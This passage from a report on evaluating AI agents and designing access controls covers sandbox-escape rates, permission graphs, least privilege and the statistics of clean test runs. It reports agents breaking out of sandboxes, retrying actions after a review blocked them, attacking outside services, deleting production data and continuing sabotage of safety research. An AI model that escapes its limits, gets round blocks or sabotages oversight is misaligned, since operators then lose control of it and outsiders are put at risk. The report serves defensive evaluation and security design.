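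**Internet access.** This condition needs a simulated internet, because the real one puts strangers at risk. Anthropic notes that open access was standard in AISI's cyber tests until the July incident. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and announced on October 1 that it could resume most work. It had tightened internet access, started monitoring evaluations as they run, and reviewed its test design.

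**An impossible task.** Anthropic built coding and data-engineering tasks that an agent could not complete without probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to get out in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. These tasks were unrelated to security, so they are closer to ordinary office work than the capture-the-flag exercises are. Evaluators should run each impossible task with and without an easy way to report that it can't be done. They also need to check that their other tasks are solvable, as AISI now does, so that they don't include impossible ones by accident.

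**Production safeguards.** Anthropic checked whether the automatic review in its coding product, which can block an agent's actions, would have stopped its July incidents. The review would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's, perhaps because that attack looked like a normal exercise. In limited replays, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after a block, but Mythos 5 often tried a similar action another way. Evaluators therefore need to run safeguards live, because applying them to an old transcript shows which actions they would block but not what the agent would do next.

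Changing one condition at a time misses the effects of combinations. A stolen login for an outside website is useless to an agent without internet access, so adding either one alone might have no effect, but adding both could lead to a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues partly dealt with this by setting all 12 conditions at random in every run and then estimating the effect of each, which uses the runs more efficiently than changing one at a time. But their model adds up the separate effects, so it would not detect a combination like this unless they added a term for it. Four conditions that are either on or off have only 16 combinations, so evaluators could test them all.

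They also recommend comparing odds instead of percentage points. Rises from 1% to 5% and from 50% to 54% are both four points, but the first multiplies the odds by about five and the second by less than 1.2. For internal agents, low percentages matter most. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 5%, evaluators would need about 280 runs of each version.

When misbehaviour is rare, evaluators may be tempted to adjust a test until it occurs. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour in the first versions of their tests and had to change them. Suppose an evaluator keeps rewriting a scenario that includes a threat to the model until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat and sees less misbehaviour. Some of that drop would occur even if the threat had no effect, because the evaluator selected the scenario for its unusually high rate of misbehaviour.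 Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues reduced this problem by trying out each adjustment on randomly chosen conditions and models.

A rate measured under special conditions also has to be weighted by how often those conditions occur at work:

r = Σ w꜀ × r꜀

Here w꜀ is the share of tasks in which condition c occurs, and r꜀ is the attempt rate under that condition. Suppose 2% of a coding agent's tasks are impossible within its permissions, and it attempts something harmful in 15% of those and 0.05% of the rest. It would make about 35 attempts in 10,000 tasks, 30 of them on the impossible ones. The 15% is Opus 5's rate in Anthropic's sandbox tasks and is probably too high for real work, because the software that ran those tests is designed to provoke misbehaviour. Anthropic says it doesn't know how often such conditions arise in deployment. A company could estimate its share of impossible tasks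 from its own records of failed and abandoned tasks.

### A coding agent on four rungs of access

Suppose a company wants to evaluate an agent that writes and repairs its software. The agent currently runs with the permissions of whichever developer starts it, which METR found was typical at four AI companies. The evaluators start with that position, the third one below, and then test the others.

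| Rung | Access at the start | Ordered attack | Ordinary task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Isolated copy | One repository, with no outside connection | Reach anything outside the sandbox | Fix a bug |
| 2. Project account | Also permission to change that repository and run its automated tests | Read another project's code | Repair a failing test |
| 3. Developer's permissions | Also everything the developer can open, including cloud computing | Read a colleague's private data | Delete unused test environments |
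| 4. Administrator | Also production systems and permission settings | Change production data without the required approval | Move a live service to new servers |

Each rung includes all the access of the one below, but real sets of permissions often don't contain one another in this way. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) looked for the smallest set of permissions needed for a task. For about 30% to 33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's online services, there was more than one such set, and the alternatives always allowed different operations. For Google's services the figure was 3.2%. On Microsoft's own scale, permissions that reach 355 endpoints (the addresses a program can call) had the same level as permissions that reach 11. Two agents on rung 2 could differ just as widely, so evaluators should report the actual permissions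 along with the rung.

The attempt rate may not rise with access. An agent with few permissions runs into more obstacles, and the agent at OpenAI that attacked the package service while working on a spreadsheet did so because it had no internet access. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the evaluators get these results:

- Isolated copy: 2 of 50 ordered attacks succeed, and the agent attempts something harmful in 6 of 1,000 ordinary tasks.
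- Developer's permissions: 40 of 50 ordered attacks succeed, and the agent attempts something harmful in 2 of 1,000 ordinary tasks.

Multiplying the rates gives about 2.4 losses in 10,000 tasks for the isolated agent and 16 for the one with a developer's permissions. An evaluation that measured only attempts would rank the two positions in the wrong order. The difference between six attempts and two could also easily be chance, since a gap at least that large would occur more than a quarter of the time if the true rates were equal.

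The multiplication works only if the attempts in ordinary tasks resemble the ordered attacks. On rung 4 they often won't, because an administrator's agent can delete the wrong database without any attack. Evaluators should therefore spend most of their rung 4 runs on ordinary tasks. Rung 2 is the best place for the planted credential. If the token appears to open a developer's account, evaluators can see whether the agent tries to reach rung 3 without being told to.

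Evaluators should also test whether an agent continues misbehaviour that is already under way, because real agents receive summaries of earlier work. AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. But Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as Opus 4.6, which a test that always starts with a blank record would not have shown.

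### What clean runs can rule out

In many of these tests the agent will do nothing wrong, and evaluators need to know how much that proves. If the true attempt rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The limit is one-sided, so it is slightly lower than the upper end of an ordinary two-sided 95% interval.

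In AISI's July test, 112 of 122 runs were clean. Even if all 122 had been, the rule would have allowed a rate of up to about 2.5%, or about 250 attempts in 10,000 tasks. The true rate could be far lower, or zero, but 122 runs are too few to establish that. To limit the expected number of attempts in 10,000 tasks to one, evaluators would need 30,000 clean runs. To limit the chance of any attempt in those tasks to 5%, they would need about 584,000.

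The reassuring zeros from July's follow-up studies have similar limits. Anthropic's percentages for the Opus 4.7 replays are consistent with 48 replays of each version. If so, the true rate after the operator's note could be as high as about 6%, despite the observed zero. GPT-5.5 delivered no malicious code in 500 runs of AISI's simulated challenges, which gives a limit of 0.6%. But those runs covered 100 scenarios, about five times each. If the model always did the same thing in a given scenario, there would be only 100 independent results, and the limit would be 3%. The right figure is somewhere in between, so testing new scenarios gives more information than repeating old ones.

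Evaluators can save many runs by concentrating on the conditions in which they expect trouble. In the example above, 2% of tasks were impossible, so 1,000 ordinary tasks would include only about 20 impossible ones. If the evaluators instead ran 1,000 impossible tasks and all were clean, the limit for that condition would be 0.3%. Because only 2% of ordinary tasks are impossible, that limit works out to at most 0.6 attempts on impossible tasks per 10,000 ordinary tasks. Getting 1,000 impossible tasks by sampling ordinary work would take about 50,000 runs.

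This works only for dangers that someone has thought of. Before July, Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that had no solution within its scope and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. Only a large sample of ordinary tasks can check for conditions that nobody has listed, though it is expensive.

### Recording the test conditions

The TIBER framework for bank tests requires the testers' report to include every leg-up, which is a good rule for documenting all this. For an agent, that means recording anything the evaluators gave it after the start and anything it got by accident, such as the head start that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy.

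Guidance specific to AI is more recent. In July 2026, an international network of government AI institutes, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, completed its first best-practice document on evaluation, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* recommends that benchmarks report an agent's authority as a vector, with a separate entry for each kind of access, and report whether that authority is the minimum for the task. The same reasoning applies to the rest of the starting position, because a label such as "internal access, safeguards on" could describe an agent on any of the four rungs.

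A usable record would include all six parts of the starting position, the exact wording of the scope, and the model and software versions. It would also include the token budget, the number of runs including failures, what the evaluators reset between runs, and whether the task had a solution within its scope. Some of these entries can change while the agent works, as when AISI's sandboxed agent identified the institute, so the record should include what the agent knew at both the start and the end of the run.

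Publishing transcripts lets other people check such a record. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues preregistered their study and released their code and transcripts, and Anthropic published the transcript of Mythos 5's attack through PyPI. A company that tests its own internal agents may be unable to publish transcripts, because they would describe its network. It could still publish the number of runs, the permissions by type and the result for each condition without showing an attacker where its systems are.

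## From test results to the design of access controls

When an agent in a test reads data unrelated to its job, the obvious fix is to remove the permission that allowed it, if there was one. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, distinguishes agents that have more access than their owner intended from agents that break through a control. AISI could narrow the internet connection its agents used against outsiders because it had given them that connection. OpenAI had not given its agents internet access, so it had no permission to revoke and had to deal with the flaws in its package service.

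Some damage fits neither description. An agent that maintains databases has to be able to delete data, and a rule that reliably prevented wrong deletions might also keep the agent from doing its job. Before changing anything, engineers need to know which steps led from the agent's starting position to the damage, and what else depends on each step.

### The permission graph

A permission graph maps those steps. Its nodes are identities, such as the accounts of people and agents, and systems, such as servers and databases. An edge is an arrow from one node to another, and means that the first can read, change or act as the second. An agent's reach is every node it can get to by following arrows from its own node.

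The three kinds of edge differ in how much further access they give. Anyone who can act as an account can do everything that account can do, and anyone who can change a program can usually decide what it does the next time it runs. Reading normally gives no further access unless the material contains a credential. The agent at PocketOS could read a file, and a token in that file let it act as the owner of the company's hosting account, a second edge that nobody at the company would have drawn.

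A hypothetical company has a coding agent and a data store of customer records. The agent can reach the records by two routes.

One route goes through the company's internal package service and its build server. The agent can publish packages to the service. The build server, which assembles the company's software, installs those packages and runs their code. The build server can also read the data store, because the company tests its software on real records.

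The other route goes through a cloud role, a set of permissions that a program can take on temporarily. The agent uses the role to start test machines, but the role can also read the secrets store, where the company keeps its passwords. One of those passwords opens the data store.

| Edge | Kind | Cost of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent → package service | Change | The agent can install packages but not publish them |
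| Package service → build server | Change | The build server needs another source of packages |
| Build server → data store | Read | Tests need artificial records |
| Agent → cloud role | Act as | The agent can't start test machines |
| Cloud role → secrets store | Read | Programs that use the role need another way to get their passwords |
| Secrets store → data store | Act as | Programs that use this password need another way in |

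Removing any one edge closes one route and leaves the other open, so the company has to remove at least two, one from each route. Any of the nine possible pairs will do. This is an instance of Menger's theorem, a 1927 result in graph theory, which states that the smallest number of edges whose removal separates two nodes equals the largest number of routes between them that share no edge. So if evaluators have found three routes with no edge in common, two removals can't be enough. If all three routes shared an edge, removing it would close them all.

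The best pair of changes is the least burdensome one, and it may include changing a permission that doesn't belong to the agent. Here the company might switch its tests to artificial records and limit the cloud role to the few passwords it needs. The agent would keep both of its own permissions, and the customer records would also be safer from everyone else who can access the build server.

An unknown vulnerability creates an edge that the map doesn't show. Suppose a flaw in the data store's software lets any machine that can connect to the store read its records without a password. The build server no longer has permission to read them, but it can still connect, so the edge from the build server to the data store is back and the agent's first route is open again.

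If the company had also stopped the agent from publishing packages, that route would have stayed closed. But if the agent's own machine can connect to the data store, the same flaw could give the agent a direct route to the records. Removing more permissions along the old routes would not close this one. The company needs a different kind of control, such as a network rule that blocks connections to the data store from every machine the agent controls.

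A second layer of access control makes a blocked route less likely to reopen. Suppose, for illustration, that each removed edge has a 10% chance of coming back within a year because of an unknown flaw, independently of the others. With one removal on each of the two routes, the chance that at least one route reopens is 1 − 0.9² = 19%. With two removals on each route, it is 1 − (1 − 0.1²)² ≈ 2%. If both removals on each route depend on the same login service, so that one flaw restores both, the chance returns to 19%. The second layer should therefore use different software and administrator credentials from the first.

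A map with plain arrows may exaggerate an agent's reach, because an arrow can't represent a step that needs two things at once, such as a stolen login and an internet connection. The map can also miss harm from a combination of permitted actions. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) point out in *Who Governs the Machine?* that a series of steps, each authorized, can produce a result that nobody approved. For example, an agent with permission to read customer records and to email outsiders can send the records out. Engineers will see this risk only if they draw the outside world as a node and trace where data can go.

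Few companies could draw such a map by hand. Kurtz and Krawiecka cite estimates that machine identities outnumber human ones by more than 80 to 1, which would mean over 80,000 in a company with 1,000 employees. Software can do part of the work. For its project on agents, NIST is considering a standard called Next Generation Access Control, which represents a company's access policy as a graph of users, objects and their attributes, and can update the policy in response to events. But such a graph contains only the access that somebody granted, so it omits stray passwords and unknown flaws, which a test with a live agent can find.

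### From a route to a change

Suppose evaluators report a route. They should first repeat it from a clean start and check each step against logs the agent could not alter. Engineers can then write the steps down as edges and sort them by origin:

- If the company granted the access, it can remove or narrow it.
- If the agent found a credential, the company has to replace it.
- If the agent used a flaw, the company has to repair it.

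The next step is to make the change in a staging copy and run two kinds of test there. The first repeats the attack. Evaluators should tell the agent what the old route was and that it is now closed, so that it uses its budget to look for a new one. The second gives the agent its ordinary tasks to find out which now fail.

Removing access can backfire, because an agent that runs into more obstacles may misbehave more often. If losing a permission triples the rate at which an agent attempts something harmful, removing it lowers the risk only if it also cuts the chance that each attempt succeeds by more than two thirds. Removing routes to valuable data will often lower the risk, but removing a harmless tool that the agent uses every day may not.

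The most dangerous use of a test result is to justify giving the agent more access. If the agent finds a route even once in fifty runs, something is wrong, and it makes sense to close the route. Finding no route in fifty runs is much weaker evidence that none exists. If a company then gives the agent production access, it also changes the starting position, so the earlier result no longer applies to the deployed agent. The company should test the new starting position before granting that access.

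Companies also have to decide which events count as findings. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) offers definitions, written for what the three US agencies call "super intelligence" (SI) agents. In an "SI control incident", an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits. A near-miss is an event that carried a foreseeable risk of such an incident. Acting on near-misses makes sense because an agent that gains administrator rights and does nothing with them has still found a way to get them.

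The agencies' definition of an incident is too narrow for a company setting permissions. They don't count an action as uninstructed if an outsider planted the instruction, for example in an email. That distinction helps to judge whether the model misbehaved, but removing an edge closes the route whether the agent would have taken it on its own or on an outsider's instruction.

### Six measures and their costs

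Most access controls rest on the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They presented it mainly as a way to limit the damage from accidents and errors, so it suits agents that delete the wrong database by mistake at least as well as agents that attack.

Zero trust is a newer idea about where to apply that rule. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207, 2020) tells organizations not to trust a user or machine merely because it is inside the network. They should decide on each request separately, considering who is asking and the state of their device, and grant access for one session at a time. An agent in such a network still starts inside, but that position gives it access to much less.

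**A separate identity for each agent.** METR's findings at the four AI companies and DTEX's test with an employee's login both support giving agents their own accounts. Separate accounts let the company take a permission away from an agent without taking it from the employee, though they don't remove any edge themselves. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it.

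The tie to a person matters because an agent with wide permissions can become a confused deputy for any employee who is allowed to give it tasks. A company can prevent this by allowing only what both of them may do:

allowed = P(user) ∩ P(agent)

The drawback is mostly administrative work. Somebody has to create, review and delete the accounts, including those of agents that exist for only a few minutes. An agent that runs on a schedule has no user when it runs, so it needs a named owner whose permissions limit what it can do.

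When an agent uses a credential it came across, the remedy is **short-lived credentials limited to a task**. According to NIST, a long-lived key works for anyone who holds it, often gives more access than it should, and tends to end up unprotected in configuration files and logs. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe the alternative as just-in-time access, where the company grants access when a task needs it and revokes it when the task ends, so an agent has no access between tasks.

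A short lifetime keeps an agent from using an old token, but a narrow scope is also needed to limit what it can do with a fresh one. An expired token would have been useless to the agent at PocketOS. But the deletion took only nine seconds, so a fresh token that lasted an hour would have allowed it unless its scope was narrower. NIST also recommends tokens that work only with a cryptographic key held by the rightful user, so a stolen copy is useless on its own.

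These credentials cause the most trouble when the company misjudges which permissions a task needs. NIST's concept paper asks how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and there is no good general answer yet. If each task needs ten permissions and the company has an independent 98% chance of foreseeing each one, about 18% of tasks will lack at least one permission and will have to wait for a person or fail.

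The OpenAI incident is the clearest support for **giving each workload its own credentials**. If 50 workloads share a login that opens all their data, an agent in any of them can reach 50 data sets. Separate logins would limit it to one. Saltzer and Schroeder's related principle of "least common mechanism" is that designers should minimize what many users share and depend on.

Separate logins take little work to maintain if software issues and replaces them. Separate services take more work and storage. Fifty private package services, for example, would each download and store the same files, and engineers would have to update all of them. A company can instead keep one shared service that workloads can only read from, though a flaw in that service could still let one workload reach another.

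**Restricted outbound traffic.** If agents in a test contact outsiders, or find an indirect way onto the internet, the company should limit where their traffic can go. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a strict list of approved destinations where possible, with all traffic passing through a monitored gateway. The company has to consider what each approved destination can itself reach, or it will repeat OpenAI's mistake with the package service. It also has to limit what agents can do at each destination, since an agent that downloads code from GitHub rarely needs to write to strangers there.

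This hardly hinders an agent that processes invoices. For a coding or research agent, it can be the most disruptive of the six measures, because much of the work is looking things up. Blocked pages can also make ordinary tasks impossible, which the company can partly prevent by storing copies of the documentation its agents use most.

Some actions, such as deleting production data, are part of an agent's job but too dangerous to leave to one decision. An organization can require separate approval before granting the higher permissions these actions need. Saltzer and Schroeder compared this safeguard to a lock that needs two keys. It is the main option when a test shows an agent misusing access it needs.

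NIST warns that frequent approval requests wear people out. Attackers already exploit this by sending someone login notifications until the person accepts one, and users whose agents ask for approval all day learn to click "allow". At two minutes each, 200 requests take six hours and 40 minutes, and nobody will read them properly, whereas five take only ten minutes. One approach NIST mentions, an approved "flight plan" for the agent's actions, can reduce the number of interruptions.

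The person who approves an action also needs the right information. Grigorev read his agent's description of its planned action and agreed with it. A list of the databases that would be deleted, taken directly from the cloud service, would have given him a better chance of noticing the mistake. The company should also keep passwords out of these exchanges, because an agent that can ask its user for input can also ask for a login. Approval also slows work, since a job that needs permission at midnight may wait until morning.

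**Clean environments between runs.** The key that OpenAI's agents found on July 19 had come from earlier runs. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, and communication between agents only through intended channels. The extra machine time is a small burden. Ten minutes of preparation for each of 1,000 runs adds about 167 hours, which software can spread over many machines. The loss of memory is a bigger problem, because an agent that starts from nothing every time repeats old mistakes and questions. One compromise is to keep notes that agents can read but only a reviewer can add to, though this takes up the reviewer's time.

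Making an agent less useful also creates a security problem. If an agent with its own narrow account can't do its work, employees will be tempted to give it their own passwords, which would restore all the access the company removed. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that protection has to be easy to use, or people will not apply it correctly. NIST makes the same point about consumers, who will keep sharing credentials with agents unless the secure way is also easy.

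### What is binding and what is advice

Most official material on AI agents' permissions is advice, but the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 requires US federal agencies to protect their information and the systems that hold it. Zero trust is one way to do so, and private companies can voluntarily follow NIST's guidance on it, SP 800-207.

US federal agencies have been slow to plan for zero trust. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026), a November report by the US Congress's auditor, covers 22 civilian agencies. By August, five had plans that addressed the federal guidance GAO selected, and 17 had not fully addressed it. Their reasons included limited staff and money. GAO made 40 recommendations. Thirteen of the 17 agencies accepted theirs, and the other four neither agreed nor disagreed. GAO compared plans with guidance and did not test networks, so an agency with an incomplete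 plan may still have good controls. But many organizations will probably have to add AI agents to their networks before they finish earlier work on access controls.

NIST's work on agents is at an early stage. Its February 2026 concept paper sets out questions, and NIST plans to produce a practice guide with worked examples. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. The project begins with agents inside an organization, where the owner has more control over the agent and the systems it uses. It leaves outside agents from untrusted sources for later.

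Two shorter publications followed. In September, NIST (2026) completed guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the blog series that had begun in August. NIST recommends existing technical standards, including OAuth 2.0, which lets one program give another limited access, and SPIFFE, which gives programs cryptographic identities. Such standards help products work together, but they don't require anyone to grant less access.

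The ten practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are explicitly voluntary. They are mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies write that the practices may also apply to organizations that deploy such agents. The joint guidance that CISA and its foreign partners issued in May is also advisory. The EU's rules for testing important financial firms are binding, but they govern how a firm runs its tests and don't set permissions for agents. A company can make any of this binding on its suppliers by writing it into a contract.

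### Where a result still holds

Before a company uses a result from somebody else's test, or from its own test last year, it has to check whether the result still applies, which depends on the kind of result.

| Result | Where it carries over | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| A route to protected data | Copies of the network with the same set-up and permissions | Removing an edge on the route |
| A success rate for ordered attacks | The same model, software, budget and starting position on the same network | A change to any of these |
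| No route found | The same conditions, for as long as they last | A new model, permission, connection or flaw |
| An attempt rate on ordinary tasks | Similar tasks with the same model, instructions and safeguards | A change in the work or in the set-up |

A route is evidence about one network and its close copies, such as AISI's staging and production platforms. Another company using the same cloud provider can't assume it has the same route, though it would be sensible to check.

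Success rates carry over less well to other networks. GPT-5.6 Sol's results on The Last Ones and Zero Energy differed so much that a company relying on either score could have badly misjudged what the model would do in its own network. Permissions should therefore depend mainly on which systems an agent could reach from its position, and much less on how often a model reached similar systems in tests.

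Adding a permission can open new routes through a network but doesn't close any. A route open to a project account is therefore also open to a developer's account on the same network that has all of the project account's permissions. Evaluators who find a route from the lower position don't need to look for it again from the higher one. Conversely, if no route exists from the developer's account, none exists from the project account, but this rule is less useful in practice because a test that finds no route doesn't prove that none exists. Neither rule applies to how often agents attempt a route.

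Clean results also go out of date. Suppose a company makes one significant change to its network each week, and each change has a 1% chance of opening a route. Even if a test in January proved that no route existed, the chance that one had opened by the end of the year would be 1 − 0.99⁵² ≈ 41%. A new model can also make a clean result out of date when the network hasn't changed, because it may be able to combine flaws that last year's model could not. A report of a clean test should therefore include the model version and the date of the network configuration tested, so that readers can tell when the result no longer applies.

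### Testing all the time

If results expire, it makes sense to test continuously. Frequent tests can greatly reduce how long a route stays open. Suppose a route opens at a random moment and each test has an even chance of finding it. The route then stays open for an average of a week and a half with weekly tests, compared with a year and a half with yearly tests.

AISI's route cost less than £150 in tokens, so a weekly run at that price would cost less than £7,800 a year. Checking the reports is more expensive than the computing. If each run produces five reports and an engineer needs half an hour for each, checking takes 130 hours a year, probably from the people who know the system best. Every change they make in response also has to go through the ordinary-task tests, or the company may gradually make its agents useless without noticing.

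Continuous testing also creates risks, because it permanently places an agent with orders to attack inside the network. If each weekly run has a 1% chance of going out of scope, the chance of at least one such run in a year is again about 41%. Anyone who gains control of the testing agent gets an attacker already inside the network, and the agent's reports list the network's weaknesses. The company has to protect the agent and its reports at least as well as an administrator's account.

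Regular tests can also make defenders less alert. Security staff who see test alarms every week may start to assume that the next alarm comes from a test too. Telling staff when a test is running doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that goes out of scope during a test sets off alarms when staff expect them.

NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that organizations test control measures with both people and AI systems before putting the controls into use. They say organizations should use AI systems for this only where out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems, and they list testing critical systems as an area that needs more work. A hospital or a power company should therefore not run attacking agents on its live network, and should use a separate copy or human testers instead.

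Most companies would do better to run different checks at different rates. Software can recalculate the permission graph after every change, without attacking anything, and flag new routes to important data. Live agents can attack a staging copy whenever the company adopts a new model, widens an agent's permissions or adds a shared service. A few more tests at random times would help catch changes that nobody reported.
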